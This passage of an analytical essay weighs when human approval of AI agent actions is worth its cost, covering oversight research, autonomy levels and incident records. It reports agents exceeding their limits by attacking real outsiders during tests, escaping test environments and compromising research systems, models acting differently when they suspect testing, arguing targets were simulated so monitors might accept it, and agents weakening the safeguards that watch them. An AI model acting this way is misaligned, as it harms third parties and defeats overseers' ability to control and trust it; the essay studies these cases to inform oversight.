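Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

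The safety driver charged over Uber's Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's idea, because the driver could have watched the road. A programmer who approves "python3 setup.py" fits it better. If the program deletes a customer's data, the records will show that a person approved the command, though the prompt gave them no way to see what it would do.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, for the reasons illustrated by the experiments above, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing flawed systems. An agency can adopt a risky algorithm by promising that an official will check its output, and if the algorithm fails, both the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

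Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the algorithm, as EASA did with those who wanted single-pilot flights.

Green is right about a system if the agency would have to give up the algorithm without the oversight rule, because the rule then does harm by making the algorithm acceptable. Even a weak check may help a little if the agency would use the algorithm anyway. Programmers were willing to run coding agents without approval prompts, so the prompts probably did little to make those agents acceptable. Insurers that want to automate denials are closer to Green's case, because state legislators have made human review a condition of using the software.

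In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticize the assumption that a person and a machine will each make up for the other's weaknesses. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining the two creates problems of its own, such as automation bias and badly timed handovers. They want lawmakers to decide first what the person is for, and to regulate the whole system, including the person's training, workload and information.

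Correcting errors is only one of the nine roles they identify. A person may also be there to stop the system in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, take responsibility, or slow things down. A requirement can fail at one of these roles and succeed at another, so the experiments on automation bias, which measure only error correction, can't fully show whether a requirement works.

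### The case for keeping oversight

Those other roles are one of the better arguments for human oversight. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment may want a doctor involved who has to give reasons and could lose their license, even if the doctor rarely overturns the software's recommendations. The argument is strong for insurance denials, which are important, relatively infrequent and based on reasons. It is weak for prompts to run a routine command, because nobody is owed an explanation and the person who approves the command is usually the one who would suffer from a mistake.

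Supporters of the AI Act can also answer part of Green's objection, because Article 14 adds to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems rather than replacing them. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system can still count as high-risk when a person is involved, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines also treat a group of agents that work together on a high-risk task as one system, so a company could not escape the rules by splitting up the task. A supplier therefore cannot skip the other safeguards by adding a human reviewer, though the reviewer's presence might still reassure a buyer more than it should.

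Other forms of oversight may work better than a stream of approval prompts. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve several dangerous kinds of action without close review. Careful developers may be more likely both to inspect comparisons and to review actions closely, but a comparison also gives them something specific to check. Nearly two-thirds of the developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

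*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how a regulator could tell good oversight from bad. The simplest method is a checklist, which can confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has been trained. The uptown New York elevators whose interlocks somebody had switched off would probably have passed a checklist. The most demanding method is an experiment that measures whether the overseers reduce harm.

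An employer could run a simple experiment by occasionally replacing a real request with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, as Anthropic did, and counting how many of the imitations its staff reject. It could also tell staff afterward which ones they missed. Anthropic's testers apparently never got this feedback, and it may have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

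## When is it reasonable to drop the approval requirement for an AI agent?

An employer that tests its staff with fake approval requests may find that they reject only one in seven of the dangerous ones. It then has to decide whether catching one in seven is worth the time staff spend on all the approvals. That depends mostly on how often the agent would do harm without approval and how serious the harm would be. Agents differ from elevators in several ways, so the history of elevators is an imperfect guide.

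### Does the comparison with elevators hold?

Companies have used the elevator's history to promote newer machines. According to Henn, Google's car designers were studying it in 2015, hoping to avoid elevators' 50-year wait for public acceptance. Waymo later listed elevators first on a web page promoting self-driving cars, *Examples of Automation That Raised Eyebrows Before Becoming Mainstream*. The page also cites a survey of just over 200 Phoenix residents who considered themselves well informed about the technology. Nearly three-quarters of them supported self-driving cars on local roads, but people who like a technology are probably more likely to read about it.

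Waymo cites only successes, so it leaves out New York's automatic shuttle. Its aviation example is safety equipment that helped pilots cut the fatality rate in commercial flying by 83 percent between 1998 and 2007. Those airliners still had two pilots, so the example supports giving people better equipment, not removing them.

The comparison is even weaker for AI agents. An elevator can only move, stop and work its doors. In 1902 the Franklin Institute's committee could test every combination of actions it thought riders were likely to try. Nobody could do that for an agent that can type any command into a computer. Elevators and most driverless metros also run in closed surroundings, whereas an agent that reads email and web pages may come across text that an attacker wrote to mislead it.

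Agents also change much more often than elevators, which could run for decades with the same controls. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared eight recent models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and five came from Anthropic alone. Each new model may respond differently to the same instructions, and a faulty one can be at work in thousands of places at once, whereas a worn door contact endangered the riders of one elevator.

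Elevators can kill people, which most software mistakes cannot, but engineers could usually make an elevator safe by stopping it. Stopping an AI agent may come too late, because a single action, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, can do all the harm.

An agent that only sorts copies of files in a sandbox with no internet connection is much like an elevator in a closed shaft. An agent on the open internet is more like a driverless car, which also operates among strangers and gets frequent software updates. California's staged permits seem a better model for such agents than a single decision to trust them.

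### When is an approval worth its cost?

Suppose a person has to approve each action of a certain kind. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, L the loss if a harmful action goes through, and c the cost of one review. Approval pays for itself while

p × d × L > c

A review is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 actions, reviewers catch 30 percent of the harmful ones, and each review costs $2, or two minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time. If a harmful action would cost $50,000, a review prevents an average loss of $1.50, so it isn't worth $2. If a harmful action would cost $1 million, a review prevents an average loss of $30 and is well worth the $2.

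Catching 30 percent may be optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands overall and about 5 percent late in a session.

| Share of harmful actions caught | Value of a review, $50,000 loss | Value of a review, $1 million loss | Loss at which a $2 review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.50 | $30.00 | $67,000 |
| 13.6% | $0.68 | $13.60 | $147,000 |
| 5% | $0.25 | $5.00 | $400,000 |

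An automatic check further lowers the value of human review, because the person can then help only by catching what the check misses. Anthropic's testers caught only six of 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode had not already caught. At that rate, a review would prevent an average of 57 cents of loss if a mistake costs $1 million, and a $2 review would break even only if a mistake cost about $3.5 million. Reviewers with their own files at stake might do better than paid testers.

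An agent also loses time while it waits for a review. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6 percent of a sample of individual Codex users had given Codex at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. An agent that has to ask permission at every step cannot do such a job overnight. People also supervise several agents at a time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own.

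A reviewer can spend less time on each approval by reading faster, but will then catch fewer mistakes. It is often better to reduce the possible loss. A spending limit, like an interlock, works even when nobody is paying attention. If the agent in the first example can spend no more than $500, reviewing a purchase prevents an average loss of 1.5 cents, so the owner can drop the approval requirement and keep the limit.

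### How often do agents do harm?

The probability that an action does harm, p, is the hardest number to estimate. For most jobs nobody has measured it, and a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten can reverse the decision. If the agent in the $50,000 example did harm once in 1,000 actions, a review would prevent $15 of loss on average, well over its cost.

Companies have published more about how often agents succeed. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its researchers' coding agents needed no human help in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent when writing code for running and serving models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent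 of those that would take four to eight. Both figures were up from March, when they were 23 and 13 percent, though OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents.

These differences are a reason to decide task by task, but a failure rate of 75 percent does not mean that 75 percent of attempts did harm, because code that does not work may fail its tests and go no further. What the agent has to do is a better guide than how often it fails. Watching a training run is mostly reading, and the typical failure is a missed problem, which an approval prompt would not prevent because the agent has not asked to do anything. Serving code eventually reaches customers, so someone should examine it before release, but approving every edit would add little.

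Longer and vaguer jobs still need people for other reasons. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in a six-month period involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a tentative finding that leading agents still struggle with open-ended research. In this kind of work a person mainly contributes direction, which they can't give through a prompt to approve a command.

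An agent can also do harm because it pursues its task hard. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations unconnected to the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the 10 involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that AISI had run 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs, compared with one of the other models' 79 runs.

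AISI (2026) reported in October that nobody outside the test was harmed. The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. The result is therefore poor evidence about an agent that books travel. But it is a warning against trusting an agent because it is competent, since these agents were trying to finish the job they had been given.

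AISI's follow-up study also tested whether a model's own judgment could replace outside approval, and the results suggest that asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable is a weak safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation and separately asked the models whether continuing would harm real people. Six of the seven models often continued in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would cause such harm. In one version, Mythos 5's working notes included an explicit instruction not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

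AISI responded mainly by restricting what agents can reach during tests and by monitoring them better. It no longer gives them internet access by default. These measures seem more reliable than having a person approve each step of a long test.

### What can a clean record prove?

A company can estimate p from its own logs. By the 3/n rule used earlier for driverless cars, if n actions in a row are harmless, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/n. To show that an agent does harm less than once in 10,000 actions, it therefore needs 30,000 harmless actions in a row.

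An agent needs a longer record of harmless actions when its mistakes would cost more. Suppose a review costs $2 and catches 30 percent of harmful actions. If a mistake would cost $50,000, dropping approval makes sense once the share of actions that are harmful is below 1 in 7,500, and it takes 22,500 harmless actions to show that. If a mistake would cost $1 million, the share has to be below 1 in 150,000, which takes 450,000 harmless actions to show. A company with many agents could collect that record sooner than a carmaker could drive 275 million miles.

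However, the record is only as reliable as the search for failures. If the people or programs that check the log find only half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a case. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A fourth case turned up in August, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, while staff were collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

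Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower, but many of the 481 million transcripts probably came from settings where the agent could not have reached an outside system. Including them is like counting the hours a car spends parked as safe driving. An employer should count only the actions in which the agent had a real chance to do the harm in question.

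The rule also assumes the actions are independent. A thousand similar commands in one session provide much less evidence than a thousand commands from different jobs. All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

A new model weakens the record much more. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to carry out an attack on an outsider. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 7 percent of runs, and the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in 32 percent. A company that had dropped approval because of GPT-5.5's clean record could not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's attempted attacks from that record. The rate can also fall, as it did from 60 percent with Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent with Mythos 5.1.

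Even those improvements are hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models suspected more often that their behavior was being tested, which may be why they behaved better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently in a setting it believed was real. Records from ordinary work avoid some of this problem, but they contain fewer dangerous situations.

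An agent's track record becomes less informative when its model or its task changes. An agent that has answered 100,000 customer emails without trouble has shown little about how it would handle the company's bank account. The old record is still useful if the tools and the possible mistakes are similar. After a model change, a cautious company could have the new model redo a sample of logged work in a sandbox, compare the results, and require approval again for the riskier actions until the new model has its own record.

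### Losses that an average hides

The p × d × L test treats the risk of each action as independent. But if 10,000 copies of an agent receive the same faulty update, they may all make the same mistake at once, much as San Francisco's blackout affected Waymo's whole fleet. The average loss per action could still be small, but the company might not survive the total. Releasing a new version to a few users first limits the damage and takes much less work than reviewing every action.

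The agent and its checkers can also make the same error. In AISI's study, Mythos 5 often argued on poor grounds that its targets were simulated and part of the exercise. A monitor that reads such an argument may accept it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents for this reason. Tests that use obviously dangerous commands may therefore overstate how many harmful actions reviewers catch when the agent gives a persuasive excuse. Blocking outside connections avoids this weakness because the agent's arguments cannot lift the block.

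Putting a price on the loss works reasonably well when money can repair the damage. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot make a leaked medical record private again. A low average loss does little to help the person whose record was leaked. A company can make some irreversible actions reversible, for example by holding every deletion for 30 days. For the rest, it is reasonable to keep the approval requirement even when the formula supports dropping it, if the reviewer has enough time and information to catch mistakes.

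The formula also doesn't account for who bears the burden and who bears the loss. The programmer does all the work of reading prompts, while a customer may suffer most of the loss from a bad command. If the choice is left to the programmer, they will turn the prompts off earlier than the customer would want.

### Levels and permits

Several researchers have proposed scales for agents that resemble the Grades of Automation for trains. Such scales go back to one with ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base theirs on what is left for the user to do:

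| Level | The user's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans and directs |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user, who can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | Acts by itself while the user can only monitor it |

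The *ARC* framework adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Most current arguments about approval prompts are about whether to move from level 4 to level 5, or how long the list of risky situations at level 4 should be.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent's autonomy should depend on its ability. A scale by Morris and colleagues, summarized in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), links higher autonomy to more capable AI. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate design choice, so a very capable agent might still have to consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic might run unsupervised. AISI's results support separating autonomy from capability, because among the OpenAI models it tested, the more capable ones attempted more unauthorized attacks.

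A single autonomy level is too coarse for an agent that does many jobs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to a permit for each task, because it separates what an agent may do from how freely it may do it. At level A1, an agent can only analyze and propose. At A2, it acts after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms. At A3, it acts alone within set limits, and at A4, it can also delegate to other agents. A shop could let its customer service agent give refunds of up to $50 on its own (A3), require approval for larger ones (A2), and let it only suggest contract changes (A1).

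Setting limits by action suits the p × d × L test, since both the chance of harm and the size of the loss vary by action. California can similarly bar driverless cars from freeways while allowing them on city streets. The drawback is that the limits take work to write, and users who find them too complicated may allow everything, as many already do with approval prompts.

Feng and colleagues also suggest "autonomy certificates", which an independent body would issue to describe how an agent behaves. These could help buyers who can't test agents themselves. But a certificate for one model would be weak evidence of how the next one behaves, so the certifier would have to test again after each major update.

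### Incident reports, liability and insurance

To estimate p better, we need reports that give the number of attempts as well as the number of incidents. AISI gave both figures for its July tests. EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. Without the number of test runs, it is impossible to tell how often an agent escapes.

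Voluntary reports are useful, but companies have a stake in how they count incidents. Anthropic, to its credit, disclosed that its first search had missed a case. That miss also shows why an outsider should be able to check, as California found with Cruise. A reporting rule for agents would also need to cover near misses, because a list of losses would leave out incidents like AISI's, which caused no harm.

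A company that is liable for the harm its AI agent causes has a reason to compare the full loss with the cost of review before it drops an approval requirement. This works only if the blame doesn't shift to whichever employee last clicked "approve". It also works poorly when losses exceed what the company can pay, or when victims can't tell which agent caused the damage.

Insurers could put a price on the risk of letting an agent act without approval. A firm that kept good logs and strict spending limits might pay less, much as well-maintained interlocks failed less often. Claims can also provide independent evidence of safety, as they did for Waymo. But an insurer needs years of claims to set a fair price, and agents change within months. Insurers also depend on accidents being spread over time, and a single flaw in a popular model could produce more claims in a week than they had planned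 for in a decade. For now, insurance seems better suited to ordinary mistakes, such as wrong refunds, than to rare disasters.

### Loosen now or wait?

One argument for loosening the requirement sooner is that many approvals achieve little. Waiting for proof may also mean waiting forever, because an agent cannot build a record of working without approval until somebody lets it. Supporters of single-pilot airliners face the same problem. The decision is also easier to reverse than most of those about elevators and trains. A company can turn approval prompts back on in minutes, but an owner who had dismissed the operators and removed the hand controls could not easily bring them back.

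On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. This suggests that a company can tighten its controls quickly, but only after it notices the problem.

The case for waiting to drop the approval requirement is strongest where an agent's good behavior depends on the limits of its abilities. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack in AISI's simulations, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas the other models that held back mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. If an agent refrains only because of practical obstacles, a more capable version may attack. This makes GPT-5.5's record of zero attacks much less reassuring.

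People may also lose the ability to supervise, as train drivers did when they came to rely on automatic protection. Programmers who stop checking agents' actions may find it hard to start again unless they practice occasionally.

Whether it is reasonable to drop approval depends on the action. It is probably reasonable now for reading files, running tests in a sandbox and making small reversible changes, because a mistake would do little harm and an automatic check catches more mistakes than most people do. For payments above a limit, permanent deletion and access to other people's systems, it makes sense to keep approval until the current model has a track record, and to ask rarely enough that the reviewer still reads each request.

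### Decisions to leave with people

Some people would keep certain decisions human even if an agent made fewer mistakes. Their argument rests on what the people affected are owed. A defendant facing prison or a patient refused treatment, for example, can reasonably want an accountable person to decide. Feng and colleagues note that some researchers go further and oppose developing fully autonomous agents at all.

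If a doctor wrongly refuses treatment more often than an agent would, some patients will suffer so that a person can remain responsible. Several states reduce this harm by requiring a doctor's decision only for refusals. But the doctor needs enough time to disagree with the agent, or the patient gets neither the agent's accuracy nor a person's judgment.

A human should also approve any change to an agent's own supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI, according to EconoTimes. The p × d × L test cannot justify letting an agent make such a change alone, because a company estimates p from what its monitors find, and an agent that weakens the monitors also makes its own record look cleaner.

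OpenAI says its people still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions are few, and each affects many later actions, so a careful review takes little effort compared with what depends on it. They are also decisions about how much risk other people should bear, and a long record of accurate work doesn't give an agent, or the company that runs it, the authority to decide that.
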